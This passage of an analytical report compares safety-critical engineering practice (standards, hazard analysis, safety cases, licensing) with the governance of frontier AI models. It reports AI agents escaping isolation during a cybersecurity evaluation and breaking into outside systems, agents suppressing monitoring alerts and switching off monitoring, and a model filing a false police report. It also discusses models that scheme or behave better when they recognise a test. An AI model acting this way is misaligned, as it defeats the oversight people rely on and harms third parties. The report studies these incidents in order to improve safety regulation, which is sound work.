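$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

teams, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the failure rate between teams. If $\sigma$ is 2 percentage points and the standard lowers the failure rate by 1.5 points, 28 teams in each group would be enough. If it lowers the rate by only 0.5 points, each group would need about 250, which would probably be too expensive.

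Teams in a trial might also follow the standard more carefully than a carmaker with a launch date to meet. A regulator could test the standard in practice by introducing the requirement in stages and randomly choosing which manufacturers start first. The manufacturers still waiting would be the comparison group. Both groups would need to record near misses in the same way from the beginning, so that more thorough reporting wasn't mistaken for a decline in safety.

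Researchers could study licensing in a similar way if states end their exemptions for gas companies in different years. They could collect gas project plans from before and after each change, hide the seals and dates, and ask experienced engineers to count dangerous omissions, such as a missing instruction about a sensing line. Explosions are too rare to compare between states, but engineers can count omissions even when no explosion follows.

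## Can safety engineering methods be applied to frontier models?

Nobody has run such trials, so for now engineers have to judge a safety method by how well it fits the product. *Frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, fit these methods poorly because they have no single purpose. The same model can draft a letter, write control software for a robot or look for security flaws in a bank's computers.

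A frontier model is one part of a larger system when a company builds it into a machine or uses it to write the machine's software. But a model can also be dangerous in itself, for example if it helps someone attack a power grid or acts against its developer's instructions.

### Parts made for no particular product

Engineers often use parts designed without a specific product in mind. A chip company may sell the same processor for brakes, airbags and windscreen wipers. In ISO 26262, such a part is a *safety element out of context*. The chip company guesses what safety requirements a carmaker will have, designs the chip to meet them, and publishes its assumptions. For example, it might assume that a separate circuit will cut the power within 10 milliseconds of an error signal. The carmaker has to check that every assumption holds in its car. Similarly, under IEC 61508, the supplier provides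 a *safety manual* that describes how the part can fail and which configuration the evidence covers.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, covers *software of unknown provenance*. This is either generally available software that wasn't developed for a medical device, such as an ordinary operating system, or software without adequate development records. The device manufacturer must record the exact version, state what the software needs to do, and consider what would happen if it failed. When classifying the danger, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail. It can then reduce the risk with something outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on an infusion pump's flow.

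A frontier model fits this definition well, but no laboratory can list all the wordings that lead its model to a wrong answer. An operating system's list of known faults, by contrast, might include "crashes when the disk is full", which an engineer can test for and avoid. If the model itself performed a safety function, it would probably belong in TR 5469's Class III, which has no known route to approval.

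### What integrators need from laboratories

AI laboratories release most major models with a *system card* that reports test results and describes safeguards. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that laboratories should also supply the evidence that customers get in other safety-critical markets. The table compares what a robot maker would need with what laboratories typically publish.

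| Evidence | What a robot maker would need | What laboratories typically publish |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Assumptions that must hold for the safety claim to be true | Usage policies and general warnings |
| Failure analysis | The ways the model can fail, and their effects | Examples of failures, and results on selected tests |
| Reliability | Error rate on the robot maker's task | Scores on general benchmarks |
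| Deliberate misbehaviour | Test results it can use to design its own safeguards | Results for a few severe risks |
| Configuration | Evidence tied to a version that won't change | Dated versions, available for a limited time |

AI laboratories concentrate on severe risks to society. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A robot maker also needs to know how often the model makes ordinary errors, such as confusing millimetres with inches.

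Suppose a model sends a robot arm 1,000 movement commands a day, and an independent safety stop fails one time in 1,000 when needed. If one command in a million would hit somebody without the stop, the robot maker can expect an accident about once in 2,700 years, but if the rate is one in 1,000, it can expect an accident about every three years. A benchmark score doesn't show which rate is closer to the model's actual rate. The robot maker could check for the lower rate by running about 3 million realistic commands in a simulator without any that would hit somebody, but it would have to repeat the test whenever the laboratory replaced the model.

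Barrett and colleagues studied the problem using an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write its software. Over 12 weeks, four people played safety experts and decision-makers. They began with the published safety case in which DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend.

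RobotCorp could not rely on DeepMind's safety case because it covered only use inside Google, with Google's staff watching. As Barrett and colleagues put it, "a customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". DeepMind also considered only severe harm, which outside reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team restricted the agent to product developers and added checks on its code and on the robots. It recommended that RobotCorp invest in developing these controls, but still did not recommend deploying the agent.

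Neither chip companies nor AI laboratories can foresee every use of their products. Chip companies can still state the uses they have assumed, and a laboratory could do the same for a few common uses of its model, such as coding. So far this has not been a priority. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, defined developers to exclude companies that build products on frontier models.

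### Hazard analysis

Engineers can use hazard analysis when the model is the danger. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA, an established method, to an AI company whose agent might send secret code to outsiders. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then maps which people and programs control which others. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it is missing, wrong, badly timed or lasts too long, and looks for what could cause the unsafe cases.

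One of the commands was an order to shut the agent down. Mylius found that the order might come too late because managers wanted to finish urgent research, or because security staff lacked the authority to insist. Tests of the model alone would never reveal this risk. But Mylius identified 18 hazards and traced only a few to their causes, so the exercise doesn't show how many dangers the method would miss.

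When Mylius wrote, AI labs' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic method for finding hazards. Critics consider systematic analysis too slow for a fast-moving industry, but Mylius replies that companies can start small. At Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in online services. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result is encouraging, but Google already knew what the services were for.

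An analyst assessing a general-purpose model has no complete list of uses to start from and must decide which harms to count. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise researchers who count only catastrophes, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model that misinterprets its goal is a hazard even when it causes less damage than that.

### Operating conditions and integrity levels

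A carmaker can limit automated driving to daylight and dry roads because the car can measure light and rain. An AI laboratory can similarly limit who uses a model, which tools it can operate and which networks it can reach. Limiting what people use the model for is much harder because, for example, the model can't easily tell whether a locksmith or a burglar is asking how to open a lock.

AI laboratories' closest equivalent to integrity levels is a set of capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce a model's risks before deployment if the model reaches the High threshold, and also during development if it reaches the Critical threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems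 without step-by-step guidance.

Feakins and colleagues see these thresholds as a possible counterpart to SILs, but the thresholds depend on what the model can do rather than on what a failure would do in a particular machine. The standard also lists methods for each SIL, whereas each laboratory decides which safeguards are enough for a capability threshold. Thresholds can also go out of date quickly. In August, OpenAI described its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

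In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers applied the car industry's rating scheme to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Severity was high by definition. Exposure could be high if Google used the model to work on Search or Android, and the reviewers weren't sure that staff could stop a problem in time. They concluded that the model probably needed a high level of rigour, but DeepMind had published no rating to compare with theirs.

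The usual definition of risk, probability combined with severity, doesn't work for the worst outcomes. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it gives an infinite risk, so a careful plan and a reckless one are rated the same. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company must add a safeguard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This avoids infinite risk values, but the company still has to estimate how much each safeguard would help.

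### Failure rates

Failure rates are the hardest of these tools to apply to frontier models because some users search for requests that get past a model's safeguards, while pedestrians don't try to hide from a detector. If a model wrongly helps with one in a million randomly worded harmful requests, a thousand random attempts would have about a 0.1% chance of success. But attackers learn from each refusal, and once somebody finds a wording that works, others can copy it and succeed nearly every time. In December 2025, CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reported that every system the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

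A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and fails to recognise only a fraction $q$ of $n$ tests. If it passes them all, only $qn$ of the results provide evidence about real use, and the usual limit of $3/n$ on the failure probability $p$ becomes

$$p \le \frac{3}{qn}$$

With 10,000 tests and $q = 0.05$, this is 0.6% instead of 0.03%. In practice nobody knows $q$, and it may shrink as models improve.

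Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. These rates come from test scenarios that give a model a reason to scheme, so engineers can't convert them into failures per hour of ordinary use. OpenAI and Apollo also found that models schemed less when they recognised a test, which may explain part of the improvement.

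### Independent protection

Independent protection works best when the model can't interfere with it. A robot's safety stop works the same way whichever model sends the commands. A company that makes DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences whether or not an AI designed them.

A laboratory's own model is harder to protect against because it runs on the laboratory's computers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Extra layers of protection help less if they share a weakness, as redundant detectors can, and a capable model can search for that weakness.

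OpenAI has since disconnected frontier training from the internet. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Like the emergency stop button on a machine, this control doesn't rely on the program it stops. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system took up to 15 minutes to detect that a model in training had reached an outside chatbot. A person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitoring detects internet access.

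### Safety cases at AI laboratories

AISI runs a research programme on safety cases for frontier AI, focused on loss of control. For a weak model, developers can use capability tests to argue that it could not cause severe harm. For a stronger one, they may have to show that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model wouldn't attempt it.

DeepMind used a capability argument in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claimed that a scheming model would need both exceptional stealth and a basic awareness of its situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini fell short in its tests. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They found no definition of "severe harm", no description of exactly which system the case covered and no hazard analysis. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to deploy the model.

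The reviewers gave two counter-examples to the claim about stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the damage from CrowdStrike's update far exceeded it. Both were accidents, so they don't show what a scheming model would do, only that one bad change can get through ordinary checks and cause enormous harm without any stealth.

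OpenAI began to adopt safety cases in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes aviation's rigour hard to match.

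In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages:

- **Research:** The model works in isolation under constant monitoring, because OpenAI doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm.
- **Internal deployment:** Employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code. OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour, after testing it, and on monitoring.
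- **External deployment:** The public can use it. OpenAI adds outside testing for its most capable models and investigates misuse afterwards.

Before a model moves to the next stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a review, using criteria that OpenAI sets itself. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient. Each stage has its own users, tools and networks, rather like an operational design domain.

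### Would safety cases create false confidence?

Feakins and colleagues object that many safety cases for AI rely on tests of a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers make careful choices throughout development, not merely because test aircraft don't crash. OpenAI's reviews partly answer this objection because they start during research. But a developer can also remove a hazard at its source, for example by leaving information about dangerous pathogens out of the training data.

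Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will produce safety cases that give high assurance, and worries that writing them encourages poor reasoning. Greenblatt would rather companies concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. But a company with a launch date may write a bad one, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. Mylius replies more convincingly that even if a company deploys a model without high assurance, a systematic hazard analysis gives it a better idea of the risk it is taking.

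AI could make the problem worse by writing persuasive safety documents that nobody in the company understands. Barrett and colleagues therefore want decision-makers to show they can explain the safety argument in their own words, challenge it, and predict what would happen if a piece of evidence were wrong. North Carolina similarly expects an engineer in responsible charge to be able to answer questions about the design. The RobotCorp team wrote tests of this kind but didn't take them. Writing them still revealed gaps in the team's understanding of a safety case it had spent weeks preparing.

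## Could frontier AI developers be held to account as engineers are?

If a retaining wall collapses, the seal on the drawings shows which engineer is responsible for the design. No individual signs for a frontier model in this way. AI laboratories publish their safety frameworks and safety cases in the company's name, and most new frontier AI laws also apply to the company.

A licensed engineer's accountability has six parts:

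1. A named person takes responsibility for the work by sealing it.
2. That person can refuse to seal it. The client can look for another engineer, but that engineer would be risking a licence too.
3. A regulator has tested the person's competence.
4. The person owes a duty to the public that comes before the employer's interests.
5. A board made up largely of fellow professionals can take away the licence.
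6. The law protects a person who reports a danger.

Engineering is weakest at protecting engineers who report dangers. North Carolina's board can discipline an engineer for failing to report a danger, but it can't reinstate an engineer who was fired for reporting one.

### What do frontier AI laws require?

Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers. California passed the first, SB 53, which is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor signed amendments to the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* passed the state House by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it in July 2026.

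The three laws share most of their wording. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days for a report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three require a report within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, or up to $3 million for a repeated violation in New York and Illinois.

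A company can face these penalties for breaking its own framework, but it decides most of what the framework contains, whereas engineers don't individually set the building codes they must follow.

The laws may also miss some important models. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and a large developer as a company that trains such models and has annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year fell below the computing threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Models below the threshold fall outside the main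 duties, however capable they are. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow as well. Most kinds involve death or injury, or harm from a catastrophe that could seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In the remaining kind, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI's duty to report the break-in under SB 53 would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived the company in this way.

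None of these laws requires anyone at the company to sign off on a model's safety. New York and Illinois require companies to name three contacts, but the main contact's job is to receive inquiries, which a junior lawyer could do.

Illinois goes furthest, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. No other state had imposed this requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including how it has chosen and empowered the senior people responsible. The lead auditor signs the report, and the company publishes a redacted copy. The auditor can't stop a release, and because the signature certifies compliance rather than the model's safety, a company that carefully follows a weak framework could get a good report.

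In Europe, companies can choose to sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way of showing that they comply with the AI Act. Under Commitment 8, a company must allocate four responsibilities for serious risks:

- *oversight*, which the code suggests giving to a board committee;
- *ownership*, meaning day-to-day management of the risks, for executives such as the head of research;
- *support and monitoring*, for an executive such as a chief risk officer who doesn't run the risky business itself;
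- *assurance*, which means checking that the system works, for internal or outside auditors.

The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment using best practices from other safety-critical industries. It focuses on how to allocate responsibilities, because that is where companies most need clarification, and includes a checklist for them.

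Commitment 8 makes it harder for executives to claim that a risk was someone else's job. But the company chooses these executives and can replace them, and they hold no licence that could be revoked.

| Part | Licensed engineer, North Carolina | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | Engineer who seals | None | Contacts for inquiries | Contacts for inquiries; lead auditor signs | Roles within the company |
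| Power to refuse | Yes | None | None | None | No personal veto |
| Tested competence | Degree, exams, experience | None | None | Auditor needs "demonstrated competence" | Company chooses suitable people |
| Duty to the public | Personal duty | Company must report incidents | Company must report incidents | Company must report incidents | Company must manage serious risks |
| Discipline | Board can revoke licence | Penalties for company | Penalties for company | Penalties for company | Fines for company under the AI Act |
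| Protection for reporting danger | Little in licensing law | Some employees | General state law only | Some employees | EU whistleblower law |

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows what these protections might do in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling information.

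Chan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The company gave no details of the information involved.

Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. They also feared that the company's statements about them would discourage former colleagues from speaking openly.

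If the three researchers had been licensed engineers, it is unclear whether they would have had a duty to notify authorities. Under both NSPE's code and North Carolina's rules, that duty applies when somebody overrules an engineer's judgement and this creates a danger. Neither side said that a manager had overruled the researchers about a specific danger.

Under the code, the researchers would also have had conflicting duties when they spoke to METR. Engineers must include all relevant information in professional reports, but they must keep an employer's information confidential unless the employer consents or the law or the code authorises disclosure. METR is a private organisation, not a public authority, so the duty to notify authorities would not clearly have justified giving it confidential material. But OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, which suggests it had consented to some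 disclosure. An ethics board would need to see what the researchers sent and what OpenAI had told them they could share.

A code alone would not have protected their jobs. In 1980 New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted that a professional code could sometimes support a claim for wrongful dismissal, but the doctor who brought the case lost. A licence could still help engineers who refuse to hide a danger, because they could tell their employer that staying silent might end their careers.

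SB 53 more directly protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that probably includes most safety researchers. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

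METR is not on the list, so SB 53 would probably not help the researchers if OpenAI dismissed them only for what they told METR. But if they had raised a qualifying danger with a manager, and could show that this contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A court would have to examine the alleged policy violations instead of accepting the company's account.

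The Institute for Law & AI identifies other gaps in SB 53's protections against retaliation. They don't cover contractors or outside evaluators, although laboratories often hire contractors to test their models. An employee's warning of a catastrophic risk is protected only if it concerns a single incident above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. A warning that a model might kill one person in each of a hundred separate accidents would not be protected unless the company had also broken the law. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can also sue for damages.

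New York left whistleblower protection out of the final RAISE Act, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. But the state's general whistleblower law already protects contractors and covers reports of serious danger to even one person, so New York may protect some people better than California does.

Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Their request would leave the protection up to the company. A legislature could instead add outside evaluators to the people employees can safely tell about a danger, at least when the company has already given those evaluators access.

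### Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession. Anyone who builds commercial AI products would have to complete standardised training, prove their competence, and follow technical and ethical rules. The profession would write standards for each field, such as medicine, and discipline its own members. An engineer who fell below the standard of care could lose the right to practise.

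Sharma argues that other forms of control are too weak. Companies have a financial reason to cut corners, governments lack expertise and can fall under industry's influence, and people who sue technology companies have rarely won. Engineers make the decisions that cause or prevent harm, so Sharma wants to give them more control over design and a reason to resist their employers.

Sharma's main example is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, and some took less than four weeks to build, test and release. Later studies found basic mistakes in how researchers had trained and tested the tools. The studies concluded that none were ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some. Under Sharma's proposal, such mistakes in a life-or-death product would be malpractice.

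The example supports licensing people who build medical tools with a clear purpose, because experts already agreed that many of the choices were mistakes. It gives less support for licensing developers of frontier models, who often disagree about what good practice is. A licence would also change little if legislatures kept the industrial exemption.

### Objections to licensing AI engineers

ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought nobody yet knew enough to guarantee reliable software. The objection is stronger for frontier AI. Nobody has a reliable method for stopping a capable model from scheming, so no examination can test whether a candidate knows one.

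But much of the work at a laboratory is more ordinary. Engineers know how to isolate a computer network, limit the passwords a program can use and check that an alarm reaches somebody. California alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. If that is true, better security engineering might have prevented the Hugging Face attack even if the models were no more trustworthy. A licence for the engineers who contain and monitor models therefore seems more workable than one for everyone who trains them.

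Another objection is that the largest laboratories would capture the profession. They employ many of the people who could write the examination, and a costly licence would make it harder for small companies to hire. Sharma worries about industry's influence over government, but industry could also influence a profession whose leading members work for a few companies. North Carolina's engineering board includes members of the public. An AI board could go further by reserving most of its seats for people with no financial ties to frontier developers, though it might struggle to find enough experts.

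It is also hard to decide who should answer for a model that hundreds of people helped to build. Engineers solve a similar problem with large buildings by dividing responsibility, so that one engineer seals the structural plans and another the electrical plans. An AI laboratory could likewise have one engineer answer for containment, another for the training data and another for safety tests.

This would work less well for the model's behaviour, which comes from the data, the rewards and the training method together. No single engineer could show command of all three in the detail that responsible charge requires, so a laboratory might name someone with little real power, who would take the blame for executives' decisions. After the Uber crash in Arizona, the safety driver was the only person a court punished. It would be fair to name an engineer only if that engineer had the power to stop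 the work.

AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code, which makes responsible charge even harder. Suppose AI agents submit 2,000 code changes a day, and a careful review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing every change would take 500 hours a day, which would require more than 60 engineers working eight-hour days. Other AI systems could do most of the checking, but then the engineer would have to know how often those systems miss problems.

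A better reply is that engineers should concentrate on the code that limits what the agents can do, because that code most needs a human reviewer. In October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An engineer in responsible charge could forbid agents to change the monitoring system and personally approve any change to it. The engineer might still approve a harmful change by mistake, but would have far fewer changes to check.

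### Licensing the company

A government could license the AI company instead of its engineers. The company controls the budget, the computers and the release date, and licensing it would avoid having to decide who counts as an AI engineer.

New York and Illinois have taken a small step in this direction. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement mostly lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. Neither state tests whether the developer is competent, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

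Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a much stronger system for frontier laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The system would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his system would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

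David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He has a point about fixed costs, because a small company might pay almost as much for assessments and resident evaluators as Anthropic would. The waiting period is a less convincing example of capture, because it would first affect whichever company had the strongest model, which could well be Anthropic. Lawmakers could exempt companies whose models are far behind the frontier.

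The power to block training would add a power of refusal that current state laws lack, and it would belong to someone the laboratory doesn't employ. The outline still puts its main duties on companies, so an engineer could help hide a dangerous result and then take a job at another laboratory. A company licence can address part of this problem by requiring the company to name a responsible executive. European aviation law, for example, makes an approved maintenance company appoint an *accountable manager* with the authority to pay for the work that safety requires.

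### Licensing the auditor

Far fewer people would need a licence if it applied only to auditors. Illinois has created the job of auditing AI developers but no profession to do it, as Bramwell (2026) points out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety, but no examination or board decides who qualifies.

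In 2025, a California Assembly committee's amendments to SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors. Illinois has given auditors until 2028, which may be too soon for a mature profession to develop, but the prospect of paid work would also persuade people to join one.

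The company chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't specify whether selling other services to the same company counts as a financial interest. This matters because in 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

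Illinois has no licensing board for AI auditors, and its penalties apply to the developer. If lead auditors were licensed, they could lose their licence for signing a careless report. Licensing would also let the state assign auditors to developers, so that a developer couldn't choose a lenient one.

### Liability and California's suit against OpenAI

Lawmakers could also leave the methods to the companies and make them pay for harm. California is testing a version of this. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when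 Hugging Face told the company.

In the suit, the state accuses OpenAI of breaking its Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the company's safety practices. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a *public nuisance*, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to make changes and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

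OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major laboratory had found, and that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The state also asks for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations it names, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be just

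$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000.$$

But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled. A million misled users would raise the maximum penalty to $5 billion, though judges can set a lower figure.

The nuisance claim may be harder to win. A California appeals court upheld a similar claim in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was poisonous. That paint was in many houses, whereas Xinhua reports that the attack reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face. California will probably have to rely on the danger that OpenAI's continuing experiments pose to everyone else.

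If the figure of 80 incidents is right, the suit has already revealed information that state reporting laws did not make public. A court order could also change how OpenAI works before anyone is badly hurt, which an ordinary claim for compensation can't do. But the state acted only after an attack. The complaint names no engineer or executive as a defendant, though it leaves room for up to 100 unnamed defendants, a common way to let a plaintiff add people or companies later.

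Four advocacy groups filed a broader suit that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites other incidents, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court order instead of compensation. Under this law, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must first show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct.
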